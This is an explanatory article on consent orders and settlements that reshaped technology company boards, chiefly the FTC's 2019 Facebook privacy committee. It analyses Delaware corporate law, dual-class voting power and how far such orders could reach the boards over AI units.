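# Consent orders and settlements that changed the boards of technology companies, and whether they could bind AI units

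## What a board-level order is and whom it binds

A board-level order is a legal order or settlement with at least one board-level term, which is a clause about who sits on a company's board of directors or one of its committees, what those people may decide, or what information they must receive. Regulators, courts and shareholders have all obtained such terms from technology companies. In the best-known example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, made Facebook set up a committee of independent directors in 2019 to oversee privacy. An independent director is not an executive or employee and has no tie judged to impair independent judgment.

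Most orders against companies concern money or products rather than the board. Orders that do affect the board have drawn new interest because some leading AI developers are AI units, meaning divisions or subsidiaries of a larger company, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet. The board responsible for such a unit is that of its publicly traded parent.

### The board and its committees

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law sets the usual pattern. Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a company's business or directs how it is managed. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* stresses that this power belongs to the directors and not to the shareholders. A shareholder with most of the votes can replace the directors but cannot order the company to launch or withdraw a product. Boards meet infrequently (Meta's met eight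 times in 2025), and executives run the company between meetings, so directors depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them.

A board can delegate most of its powers to a committee. For companies incorporated since July 1996, the Delaware Code lets the board designate a committee of one or more directors, which can exercise the board's authority as far as the board's resolution or the company's bylaws allow. The committee cannot change the bylaws, and it cannot approve or recommend a step that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote, except the election or removal of directors.

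A board can usually undo by resolution what it created by resolution. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that the company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, reports that in June 2025 the board disbanded its privacy and product compliance committee and gave the work to a new audit and privacy committee. The 2019 order still applied, so the new committee oversees the privacy programme that the order requires, and its members must meet the order's tests of independence. The same three directors also oversee the accounts, internal audit, cybersecurity, youth safety and generative AI, so the order evidently does not require a committee dedicated to that programme.

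The certificate of incorporation, a company's founding document, takes precedence over its bylaws, committee charters and board resolutions. Under the Delaware Code, the certificate may do things a committee charter cannot: transfer some of the board's powers to other people, let one class of shares elect particular directors, or give certain directors more votes than others. Shareholders must vote to amend the certificate, so its terms are harder for a board to undo, but also harder to obtain if someone who controls most of the votes opposes them.

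### How directors win and lose their seats

At a listed company, a nominating committee typically proposes candidates, the board puts them forward, and shareholders vote at the annual meeting. Meta's board may not nominate anyone without a favourable recommendation from a committee of independent directors. Nasdaq, where Meta's shares trade, exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder has most of the votes, from its rules on independent board majorities and independent nominations. Meta says it chose to have an independent majority and an independent committee, but the committee is only partly a choice, because the 2019 order sets its own independence requirements for the directors who make nominations.

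A stricter voting rule may do little to change who sits on a board. Meta elects directors by plurality, so the nominees with the most votes win and withholding a vote has no effect on the result. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* instead require a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, and the board expects any director who falls short in a re-election to offer to resign. But Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the votes, so any director they both support will get a majority.

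High-vote shares produce this result. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 10 of them, each with ten votes, and the public owns 90, each with one vote:

- Founder: 10 × 10 = 100 votes
- Public: 90 × 1 = 90 votes

With 10% of the equity, the founder casts 100 of 190 votes, or 52.6%, and can fill every seat on the board. More generally, if nobody else has high-vote stock, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of all shares has a majority when 10*f* is greater than 1 − *f*, which means *f* must be more than one-eleventh, or about 9.1%.

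In April 2026 Mark Zuckerberg held about 342 million of Meta's 2.54 billion shares, and nearly all of his shares carried ten votes each. This gave him roughly 60.8% of the votes with 13.5% of the shares. If every other shareholder backed a rival list of directors, that list would still lose, with about 2.20 billion votes to his 3.42 billion. Zuckerberg is therefore a controlling shareholder, meaning one with enough votes to elect or remove directors alone. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal, asks the board to phase out the extra votes within seven years or some other period that the board can justify. The proposal needs a majority of the votes cast to pass, and the extra votes count toward that total.

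Under the Delaware Code's default rule, holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can also remove any director, with or without cause. The main exception is a classified board, whose members serve staggered terms, with only some seats up for election each year. Shareholders can remove a director from a classified board only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Meta's board is not classified today, but it will become classified automatically if the high-vote shares ever lose their majority of the votes. For now, an independent director who displeases the controlling shareholder can expect to lose the seat by the next annual meeting unless some other rule protects it, so anyone drafting a board-level order has to account for that risk.

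### Consent orders and whom they bind

A consent order is a binding agency order or court judgment whose terms the company has agreed to. Lawyers also use the terms consent decree, consent judgment and stipulated order. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining consent decree*, describes the court version as a bargain in which the government gets enforceable duties without the risk of losing at trial, and the company avoids years of litigation and, usually, any admission of wrongdoing. The two sides often negotiate before the lawsuit is filed. When the United States sued Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, in 2019, it filed a 17-page proposed order with the complaint.

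A consent order gets its binding force from either a federal court or the FTC. A negotiated order filed in federal court has the force of law once the judge approves and signs it, and a company that breaks it is in contempt of court. The FTC can issue a consent order itself, after 30 days of public comment. According to Rijo, a company that breaches a final FTC order faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

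A board-level order binds the company that signed it and usually its successors, so a sale or a change of name does not end the duty. It does not bind rivals in the same industry. It also reaches directors and officers, because a company can act only through people, and the federal rules of procedure extend a court's injunction to a party's officers and agents who have notice of it. A founder who is also chief executive must respect the order when running the company, but it is much less clear that an order addressed only to the company limits how the founder votes as a shareholder at the annual meeting. An authority that wants to constrain those votes would do better to make the founder a party or to have the protection written into the certificate of incorporation.

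### Derivative suits

Shareholders can also obtain board-level terms through a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. The right to sue someone who has harmed a company normally belongs to the company, so the board decides whether to use it, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Any recovery in a derivative suit goes to the company. A settlement needs a court's approval and can include money, changes in governance, or both. Meta's derivative settlement of November 2025 was for $190 million, according to the investors behind the PRI proposal.

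In 2025, Alphabet settled a lawsuit that shareholders had filed in 2021, alleging that the company's leaders had exposed it to antitrust cases by letting it behave anticompetitively in search, advertising and its app store. The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of directors and officers, reported that Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on rebuilding its compliance structure and to create a board committee for risk and compliance. The blog points out that the settlement could be called a cost to the company rather than a benefit, since the company itself pays, and that $500 million spread over a decade is worth less than $500 million today. Both points are fair, and they make the committee a larger part of what the shareholders won. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) dates the committee to October 2025 and lists all its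 members as independent.

### Telling a board-level term from the rest of an order

One order often mixes several kinds of term. The 2019 Facebook order, as the FTC (2019) described it, has all of the usual ones:

- **A fine.** Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Once a company has paid, a fine asks nothing more of it.
- **Product restrictions.** Facebook may not use a phone number for advertising if it obtained the number for a security feature such as two-factor login. Outsiders can sometimes test for a breach without knowing anything about the board.
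- **A compliance programme run by management.** Staff must carry out a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, and write down what they decided.
- **Board-level terms.** An independent nominating committee chooses the members of the privacy committee, and only a supermajority of the board can dismiss them.

A duty to appoint a compliance officer is ordinarily a matter for management, because the officer is an employee. In the Facebook order, though, the board's privacy committee approves the compliance officers, and only it can remove them. That is a board-level term because it gives directors a decision the chief executive would otherwise make. The order also requires the assessor, the outside professional who tests the privacy programme, to report to the privacy committee every quarter. This too is a board-level term, because the board would be no better informed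 if the assessor reported only to management and the regulator.

An order can be very large and contain no board-level terms. In August 2026 a coalition of 51 attorneys general settled claims that Instagram and Facebook harm children. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include payments of up to $17 billion over ten years, a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use, and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reported that a federal judge signed the judgment on the day of the announcement. These terms may affect teenagers' lives more than any board committee could, but nothing in the Attorney General's list changes who sits on Meta's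 board, what the directors decide or what information they receive.

### The duty that exists without an order

Delaware directors already have a duty to oversee the company, but it is limited. Directors are fiduciaries, which Lumen Learning's textbook defines as people who hold power for another's benefit. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out the oversight duty in the *Caremark* case of 1996, and the state's Supreme Court settled the test in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Shareholders must show either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system of reporting and control, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Both amount to bad faith, because the directors knew they were not doing their job. A bad decision, a missed warning or gross negligence is not enough. Such claims seldom succeed, though in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let one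 proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board that hears only good news from management has a decent defence. That defence is harder to use when an order puts an outsider's findings in front of the directors.

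### The main cases

Most of the precedent comes from six cases. Samsung's differs from the others because its committee sits outside the board, and the company set it up under pressure from a court but without an order.

| Year | Company | Who imposed the change | What changed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Microsoft | Federal court, in an antitrust suit by US states | Compliance committee of directors who had never worked for the company | Five years, later extended to 2011 |
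| 2018 | Tesla | Securities and Exchange Commission, by court-approved settlement | Elon Musk gave up the chair; two new independent directors joined | Three years for the bar on chairing |
| 2019 | Facebook (now Meta) | FTC, by consent order | Privacy committee of independent directors | 20 years |
| 2020 | Samsung | Samsung, at the prompting of a Seoul criminal court | Outside compliance committee for the main Samsung companies | No fixed term |
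| 2020 | Alphabet | Shareholders, by derivative settlement | Advisory council with outside experts on workplace equity and inclusion | Ten years of funding ($310 million) |
| 2025 | Alphabet | Shareholders, by derivative settlement | Risk and compliance committee of the board | Ten years of funding ($500 million) |

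## Choosing the legal route and knowing its limits

The six cases changed company boards through different legal routes, and the route largely determines what an order can contain. No outsider has a general power to rearrange a company's board. An agency, a state or a shareholder has to allege that someone broke a particular law, and the resulting changes have to address that allegation. Five routes matter most for technology companies. One is enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors.

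| Route | What the complaint must allege | Who must agree to a settlement | What a contested case could produce | What usually takes consent | Penalty for disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order | Unfair or deceptive practice, or unfair competition | Company; majority of commissioners | Order to stop, plus terms reasonably related to the breach | Board committee with protected members | Up to $53,088 per violation, through a federal court |
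| SEC settlement | Breach of securities law, such as misleading investors | Defendant; majority of commissioners; judge, if the case is in court | Fines, injunction, ban on a person's serving as a director | New board seats, a separate chair | Contempt of court |
| State attorney general's judgment | Breach of state consumer or business-fraud law | Attorney general; company; judge | Fines for a first breach, injunction, sometimes a monitor | Terms that go beyond the alleged breach | Contempt; extra fines in some states |
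| Antitrust decree | Unlawful monopoly, agreement or merger | Justice Department, FTC or states; company; judge | Conduct rules, a break-up, and in Microsoft's case a board committee | Terms with no clear link to competition | Contempt |
| Derivative settlement | Breach of duty by directors or officers | Shareholder plaintiffs; defendants; company; judge | Damages paid to the company | Nearly all governance terms | Contempt, if the terms are part of the judgment |

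### What each route is good for

The FTC is weakest against a company's first offence. It can order the company to stop a deceptive practice, but it generally cannot fine the company for past conduct unless the company also broke a specific rule, such as the children's privacy rule in the Musical.ly case. Since the Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management* decision in 2021, the FTC also cannot recover consumers' money through its ordinary power to seek injunctions. State attorneys general often have more leverage. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, even for a first offence and without an earlier order.

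States can sometimes have directors barred too. In 2024, after a contested trial, a New York judge barred Donald Trump and two of his sons from serving as officers or directors of New York companies for two or three years, and kept an independent monitor at the Trump Organization. An appeals court threw out the financial penalty of roughly $500 million in August 2025 but upheld those restrictions. The case concerned false financial statements at a family business, so it is a distant precedent for a listed technology company. But it shows that a court can restrict who runs a company when a statute supports it and the evidence concerns the company's leaders.

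The SEC has the most direct power over an individual's board seat. It can ask a federal judge to ban someone from serving as an officer or director of any listed company if they have committed securities fraud and their conduct shows them unfit. The SEC sought such a ban when it sued Elon Musk in September 2018, and the threat of it led Musk to agree within two days to a milder and more specific remedy, giving up Tesla's chair. The SEC was already using settlements to change boards in 1974, when the toymaker Mattel agreed to add enough outside directors to form a majority of its board. The breach has to concern investors, so an unsafe product is not a securities violation unless the company misled shareholders about it.

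Antitrust law offers the best evidence that a court can require a board committee without the company's agreement. Nine states refused to join the federal government's settlement with Microsoft and argued for stronger remedies in court. In November 2002, more than four years after the first complaint, they obtained a judgment that included the compliance committee of outside directors. When the Justice Department settles an antitrust case instead, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires 60 days of public comment and a judge's finding that the settlement serves the public interest.

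Derivative suits are at the other extreme, because their governance terms come almost entirely from bargaining. A judge who finds that directors breached their duties will normally award damages to the company, so shareholders who want a new committee or reporting line have to negotiate for it. Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025), the list of reforms in its derivative settlement, opens with a whistleblower programme that bars retaliation and lets employees report suspected violations anonymously. That may help directors learn about problems, but it is a much smaller change than the committee Alphabet's shareholders won. Delaware has also recently narrowed the grounds for suing directors and controlling shareholders, which gives plaintiffs less to bargain with.

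### The two steps in the Facebook case

The FTC got around its first-offence problem at Facebook because it already had an order in place. The sequence ran as follows:

1. In 2012 the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy, in a complaint with eight counts. Facebook settled without paying a fine. It promised not to misrepresent its privacy protections, and to run a privacy programme with outside audits, under an order due to last 20 years.
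2. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken that order and referred the matter to the Justice Department.
3. On 24 July 2019 the Justice Department filed a new complaint together with a settlement that Facebook had already signed. Five of the six counts alleged breaches of the 2012 order. The sixth alleged a fresh deception, about using security phone numbers for advertising.
4. On 23 April 2020 Judge Timothy Kelly, of the federal trial court in Washington, approved the settlement.
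5. On 27 April 2020 the FTC replaced its 2012 order with the stricter one that created the privacy committee, over the dissents of two commissioners.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) imposes the $5 billion penalty but, unusually, does not itself set out the new privacy rules. It provides that Facebook "shall consent" to the FTC's reopening the old case and substituting a new order, which appears as Attachment A. Facebook also gave up its right to a show-cause proceeding, in which the FTC asks a company why an existing order should not change.

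The FTC and the court each had a power the other lacked. Under Section 5(l) of the FTC Act, a company that violates a final FTC order owes a civil penalty for each violation, but only a federal court can impose it. At a hearing that the FTC (2024) transcribed, Meta's lawyer argued that the Commission has no authority to enforce its own orders. The court could impose the penalty and approve the settlement, but a breach of a purely judicial order would lead to contempt proceedings rather than penalties under Section 5(l). Placing the new rules in an FTC order kept those penalties available for future violations. The FTC (2020) explained that, under the settlement, it could not amend the 2012 order until the court had acted.

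The drafters did not say whether Attachment A was also part of the court's order. This did not matter until 2023, when the FTC proposed further changes and Meta asked the court to stop the agency. Judge Kelly ruled that the attachment was not part of his order, so he had no jurisdiction. In *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025), the appeals court reversed that ruling. It read the consent decree as a contract, found the text ambiguous, and turned to Kelly's 2020 opinion, in which he had repeatedly described the rules in the attachment as terms of the court's order. A breach of the privacy rules should therefore expose Meta to contempt as well as civil penalties, but the ruling also lets Meta argue in court that the original bargain binds the FTC. The drafters could have avoided two years of litigation by stating whether the attachment was part of the judgment.

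Twitter went through the same steps. According to *United States v. Twitter, Inc.* (2023), the government alleged that the company had broken a 2011 FTC order, again by using contact details for advertising without saying so. The two sides filed an agreed settlement on the same day as the complaint, and the court entered it the next day. Twitter paid $150 million.

### What a prior order adds to the government's bargaining power

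Civil penalties add up quickly on a platform with billions of users. At today's maximum rate, about 94,000 violations would reach $5 billion, and Facebook had more than 2.2 billion monthly users in 2018. Courts weigh harm, good faith and ability to pay, so a judge would not simply multiply the maximum by the number of users. The court would also have to decide whether one misleading setting counts as a single violation or as one for each person who saw it. But a company facing that question has reason to settle, and it may give up things other than money.

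In return, the settlement released Facebook, its officers and its directors from any claim that they had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations the government had not discovered. It also released them from consumer-protection claims under the FTC Act that the agency already knew about. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other organisations told the court that such a broad release made the deal unfair. The government answered that it knew of no other violations, so it was giving up nothing. That is a good answer for the known claims but a weak one for undiscovered breaches of the 2012 order, because Facebook received real protection against those and the government could not say how much it was worth.

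The settlement also gave the Justice Department the same rights as the FTC to request compliance documents, monitor the company and approve the assessor. If a future FTC lost interest in the order, the Justice Department could still check compliance.

### The remedy has to fit the violation

The FTC has wide discretion over the remedy in a contested order, and courts should step in only where the remedy has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), after the FTC told a coat maker to stop using the name "Alpacuna" for a fabric that contained no vicuña. The Court sent the case back because the FTC had not properly considered whether a milder remedy, such as a clearer label, would have been enough. Later decisions let the FTC forbid related conduct as well as the exact practice it proved, which lawyers call fencing-in.

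To support a board-level term, the complaint should therefore describe a failure of oversight as well as harm to users. If an agency proves only that an engineer mislabelled a setting, a new committee of directors would look like a poor fit. The fit is much better if the agency proves that executives ignored repeated warnings, or that nobody told the board about them. The 2019 complaint included allegations of this second kind. It said that Facebook failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme and considered a developer's financial value when deciding whether to enforce its rules. According to Law & Crime, Kelly wrote that the allegations suggested "grossly insufficient transparency and accountability" in executives' privacy decisions. That sentence contains most of the reasoning needed to connect the violation to a board committee.

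A contested order must also be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable data-security programme. The order did not identify what the laboratory had to stop doing, so no judge could have determined when it was in contempt. Board-level terms meet this requirement more readily, because it is easy to check whether a committee has three independent members and meets every quarter. It is harder to check whether a privacy programme is "reasonable". Facebook's settlement contains both kinds of term, and Facebook waived its right to challenge their validity. The FTC would not have had that waiver if it had won at trial instead.

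Some statutes give an agency express power over directors. The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, lets the FTC make a company remove a director who sits illegally on the boards of two competitors, and banking regulators can remove a bank's directors for serious misconduct. The consumer-protection provisions of the FTC Act give no such power, so an agency that relies on them has to argue from the general power to stop a practice and prevent its return.

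### Could the FTC have won the same terms at trial?

In opposing further changes to the order, Meta has since argued that the FTC got relief through the settlement that it could not have won in court. The claim is plausible, but it has to be assessed separately for the fine and the governance terms.

Facebook told the court in 2020 that its $5 billion fine was orders of magnitude more than the FTC could reasonably have won at trial. The government put the fine at $5.56 per violation, which implies about 900 million violations. In the leading contested case, against the satellite broadcaster Dish Network, a court had awarded the federal government $168 million for 66 million violations of telemarketing rules, or $2.54 each. At that rate, 900 million violations would come to about $2.3 billion, a little under half of what Facebook paid. So "orders of magnitude" looks too strong if the government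 could have proved every violation it counted, but fair if the fine is compared with the FTC's largest penalty in a case without alleged consumer harm, which was $22.5 million. An appeals court sent even the Dish award back for recalculation in 2020. The government seemed to accept that a trial was unlikely to bring in more than $5 billion.

The governance terms are harder to judge because nobody tried to win them at trial. The three commissioners who voted for the settlement partly shared Meta's view, writing in 2019 that a court would not have given the FTC a free hand to reorganise Facebook's governance. But both sides had a motive to describe the deal as tougher than a verdict, because the commissioners were defending it against critics who called it weak and Facebook wanted the judge to approve it. The wording of Section 5(l), which lets a court issue mandatory injunctions to enforce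 an FTC order, and the Microsoft judgment, in which a court imposed a board committee after a contested hearing, both count against their view.

A court could probably have ordered some form of independent privacy oversight if the government had proved failures by the company's leaders. It seems much less likely that a judge would have ordered the whole package, including its rules on who nominates committee members and how many directors must agree to dismiss them. Meta's claim is therefore strong for the package as a whole but unproven for the committee alone.

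Even if Meta is right, that does not make the order invalid. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge may approve a consent decree with broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial. The terms must fall within the general scope of the case and further the aims of the law underlying the complaint. The parties still dispute whether the FTC can add to a negotiated order later without Meta's agreement. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports the government's position that Meta negotiated knowing that the statute lets the FTC modify its orders.

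### Federal orders and state law on directors

Federal agencies enforce federal law, but state law determines who elects a company's directors and what those directors may do. Although a valid federal order prevails where the two conflict, courts hesitate to read a general federal statute as permission to rewrite corporate law. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an SEC rule barring stock exchanges from listing companies that took voting power away from existing shareholders. The court held that Congress had not given the SEC such control over how companies distribute votes. The FTC would face a similar objection if it tried, in a contested case, to abolish Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares because of a privacy violation.

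Orders usually avoid this conflict by requiring the company to use powers it already has. A Delaware board can already create a committee, so an order to create one overrides nothing. But a change to the certificate of incorporation needs the approval of shareholders, most of whom are not parties to the case. Delaware lets a company reorganising under a federal bankruptcy court amend its certificate and reconstitute its board without a vote of directors or shareholders, but it has no equivalent exception for a company that settles with the FTC.

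An order could require the board to propose and recommend an amendment, but the company cannot promise how its shareholders will vote. At a company with a controlling shareholder, the authority can solve this by getting that shareholder's written promise to vote in favour, or by requiring the vote to be held before the settlement takes effect. The 2019 order named Zuckerberg but did not impose such a duty on him. Its definition of "principal executive officer" covers him for as long as he runs the company, but only when "acting solely in his official capacity", so it does not cover his votes as a shareholder.

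### The court's approval in April 2020

Kelly took nine months to approve the deal, but he applied a lenient test. He had to decide whether both sides had validly consented and whether the settlement was fair, reasonable and in the public interest. He could not ask whether it was the best available remedy, or assume that the government would have proved its allegations. Under appeals-court precedent, judges should keep in mind that modest terms may reflect weaknesses in the government's case, and that the executive branch decides how to enforce the law.

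This left little room for outside objections. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that the penalty was too low and that the order did not require meaningful changes to Facebook's business. It suggested a full code of fair information practices, or undoing the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Kelly replied that leaving out such measures does not by itself make a settlement unreasonable. The objectors also could not enforce the order themselves, because outsiders can generally enforce a government consent decree only if the government expressly agrees. For users or civil-society groups to have that power, the settlement has to grant it.

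Kelly was uneasy about the result. EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020) quotes him calling the alleged conduct "stunning" and "unscrupulous", and saying he "might well have fashioned different remedies" if the choice had been his. He also warned that the court "may not apply quite the same deference" to a proposed settlement if the government returned with another alleged violation.

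The warning gives Meta some reason to comply, since the court might not approve a second settlement so easily. But it applies only if the parties bring the court a new settlement, and in 2023 the FTC instead reopened the case on its own docket. The appeals court later cited the warning as evidence that Kelly had kept power over the FTC order's terms, because he could hardly threaten consequences for breaking rules that his court had no authority to enforce.

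## Creating an independent committee: the Facebook privacy order of 2019

The board-level terms that Kelly approved are in Part X of Attachment A, which took effect with the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Part X fills less than three of the order's 21 pages. Paragraph A creates the privacy committee, B lets a nominating committee control who sits on it, C requires an amendment to Facebook's certificate of incorporation, and D leaves directors' fiduciary duties unchanged.

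### The privacy committee

Facebook had 120 days to set up the committee, either by creating a new one or by amending the charter of an existing one. It created a new one, and the *Charter of the Privacy Committee* (2020) took effect on 12 May 2020, 15 days after the FTC issued the order.

Every member of the privacy committee must be an independent director, and the nominating committee decides whether a relationship would interfere with a director's independent judgment. The nominating committee also assesses members' competence. Members must be able to understand compliance programmes and to read and understand privacy policies, and must have any other relevant experience the job reasonably requires. An experienced director of almost any large company could meet these requirements without ever having worked on privacy or software.

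The committee must hold at least four regular meetings a year. Each quarter, management briefs it on the state of the privacy programme, compliance with the order, and material risks, including any that management raised at an earlier meeting and has not yet fixed. The assessor's quarterly meeting with the committee includes a session without management.

The order sets no minimum size for the committee. Delaware law allows a committee of one, so Facebook could perhaps have complied with one or two directors. The three-member minimum comes from the charter, which the board can amend. An authority that wants at least three members should put the number in the order.

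### The nominating committee

Paragraph B allows Meta's board to appoint or nominate only directors whom the nominating committee recommends. The board also needs that committee's recommendation to add or remove members of the privacy committee. The board and the nominating committee must therefore agree on each member of the privacy committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, sits only on the board, so he cannot simply appoint an ally.

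Part X requires members of the nominating committee to be independent directors, but it does not specify how they are chosen or protect them from removal. The definition of independence is circular because it depends on the nominating committee's own opinion, so the first members in effect vouched for one another. Meta's charter for the nominating committee describes it as acting by delegation from the board. Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect that board, so his influence over the privacy committee is indirect but considerable.

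Paragraph B also restricts only the board's nominations. Meta's bylaws let shareholders nominate candidates too. If the nominating committee refused to recommend someone Zuckerberg wanted on the board, he could nominate that person himself as a shareholder and elect them with his own votes. The new director would still need the nominating committee's recommendation to join the privacy committee, but a board with enough new directors could appoint a different nominating committee.

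Other shareholders have no comparable influence. *Meta AGM Results*, published by corpgov, reports that John Elkann, a member of the nominating committee, was re-elected in May 2026 with 82.7% of the vote. Zuckerberg's shares carried about 66% of the votes present at that meeting. If he voted for Elkann, no more than about half of the other votes went the same way. Elkann had attended fewer than three-quarters of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which often reduces support for a director.

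### The removal rule in numbers

Paragraph C gave Facebook 180 days to add a rule to its certificate of incorporation. Under that rule, removing a privacy committee member from the board solely for good-faith committee work requires the approval of shareholders holding at least two-thirds of all outstanding votes. The same threshold applies if shareholders give another reason but intend to evade the rule. When the FTC announced the settlement in 2019, it referred to a supermajority of the board, but the order requires a supermajority of shareholder votes.

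The rule belongs in the certificate of incorporation because a bylaw would not have been enough. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that required a two-thirds vote to remove directors, because the Delaware Code lets a simple majority remove them. The Code does allow a certificate to require a larger vote.

Paragraph C extended the deadline if a lawsuit or another authority delayed the amendment, but not if shareholders rejected it. Rejection would have put Facebook in breach. Zuckerberg could prevent that by voting yes, which gave him a strong reason to do so even though the order did not bind him as a shareholder. Once the rule is in the certificate, Facebook may not alter it while the order lasts.

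To see how much help the rule forces a founder to find, let *f* be the founder's share of all votes and *x* the fraction of the other votes needed for a removal. The others hold 1 − *f*, so a removal succeeds when

*f* + *x*(1 − *f*) ≥ 2/3, which gives *x* ≥ (2/3 − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Zuckerberg's voting share was nearly 60% at the time of the settlement. With 58%, he would have needed about 21% of the other votes to reach two-thirds ((0.667 − 0.58)/0.42). With the 60.8% that Meta reported in its 2026 proxy statement, he needs about 15%.

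| Founder's share of all votes | Share of the other votes needed for removal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 55% | 25.9% |
| 58% | 20.6% |
| 60.8% | 15.0% |
| 65% | 4.8% |
| 66.7% | None |

In April 2026 Meta's shares carried 5.62 billion votes, so two-thirds came to 3.75 billion. Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion and would have needed about 328 million more. BlackRock and Fidelity's parent FMR, the two outside investors that Meta listed as holding more than 5% of its ordinary shares, had about 292 million between them, so he would have fallen slightly short even with their support.

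Because the rule counts all outstanding votes, not voting has the same effect as voting against the removal. Meta (2026) reported that shares with 92.19% of the voting power were present or represented at its annual meeting in May. At that turnout, Zuckerberg would have needed 18.6% of the other votes present to remove a member.

Zuckerberg might be able to get the 328 million votes he would need from other shareholders to remove a director. At the same meeting, the proposal to phase out ten-vote shares won 26.5% of the vote. If he opposed it with all his shares, other shareholders cast at most about 389 million votes on his side, and fewer if some of the shares present did not vote on the proposal. So his outside support on a contested governance question was in the same range as the support he would need to remove a director. Shareholders would probably be less willing to help him dismiss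 someone for doing privacy work, but he would not need to persuade very many of them.

A threshold fixed as a share of all votes also weakens as the founder's share, *f*, grows. To require half of the other shareholders' votes, the threshold would have to be (1 + *f*)/2, which is 80.4% at Zuckerberg's 2026 share. Excluding the controlling shareholder's votes and requiring a majority of the rest would be simpler.

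### What the removal rule leaves out

The bigger weakness of the two-thirds rule is that it does not protect a member who is not re-elected. Meta's directors serve one-year terms, and Part X does not require the nominating committee to recommend a privacy committee member again or shareholders to vote for one. The amendment treats removal and the end of a term as different events, since a director serves until a successor takes over or until the director's "earlier death, resignation or removal". Zuckerberg can replace a director at the annual meeting without outside votes, so the rule can protect an unwelcome member only for the rest of a one-year term.

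The FTC could argue that dropping a member over privacy work is an attempt to evade the rule. But the circumvention clause applies only when shareholders remove a director. The appeals court has read the settlement as a contract, so the FTC would have to overcome the ordinary meaning of "remove".

The two-thirds rule also protects a director's seat on the board but not on the privacy committee. Under paragraph B, the board can remove a member from the committee by an ordinary vote if the nominating committee recommends it, and neither body has to give a reason. The 2020 charter has members serve at the board's discretion, subject to that recommendation. The two-thirds rule covers only directors "serving on" the committee, so on a literal reading, an ordinary majority could remove a director from the board once that director had lost the committee seat.

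A violation would also be hard to prove, because the main part of the rule covers a removal "solely" for committee work. If the founder removed a member over both their stance on privacy and their attendance record, the removal would not be solely about privacy, and a challenger would have to show an intent to circumvent the rule. Publicity may discourage such removals, because Meta has to tell investors when its directors change and other directors might resign in protest, but this would not help a removed member in court.

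In May 2026 two of the committee's three members, Hock Tan and Tracey Travis, left the board when their terms ended. Meta described both as retiring. Had either wanted to stay, their service could still have ended the same way, and the two-thirds rule would not have applied. An order could prevent this by requiring the company to renominate members for a set number of years and by getting the controlling shareholder to promise to vote for them.

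### Directors' duties and the charter's legal force

Under Paragraph D, the order does not change directors' fiduciary duties. Members of the privacy committee therefore owe their loyalty to Meta and its shareholders, as its other directors do, and do not represent Facebook's users or the FTC. If a lawful new product would collect more data and earn more money, Part X does not require a member to oppose it. Joining the committee also does not expose a director to a stricter standard of liability than the *Caremark* test. This makes members easier to recruit, but it also means a passive member runs little personal risk.

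Paragraph D does not excuse directors from obeying the order, though. Under Delaware law, a director who knowingly lets the company break the law acts in bad faith, and a binding FTC order is part of the law Meta must follow. Chopra (2019), one of the two commissioners who voted against the settlement, made a similar point about federal law in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. He argued that an FTC order binds a company's officers and directors even when it does not name them. He cited *United States v. Greyhound* (1973), in which a court held corporate officers liable for breaches of an agency's order because they had to take all reasonable steps to secure compliance.

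The quarterly briefings make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a risk. If the assessor has raised the same risk at four meetings in a row, the minutes should show that the directors knew about it. This may be the main way Part X affects their risk of personal liability, since it gives them more knowledge without changing their duty.

The 2020 charter includes a disclaimer that it is "not intended to establish by its own force any legally binding obligations". This makes little difference to anything that Part X requires, because the order obliges Facebook to adopt a charter with specified contents. If the committee stopped meeting with the assessor, the company would be in breach of the order regardless of the charter's legal force.

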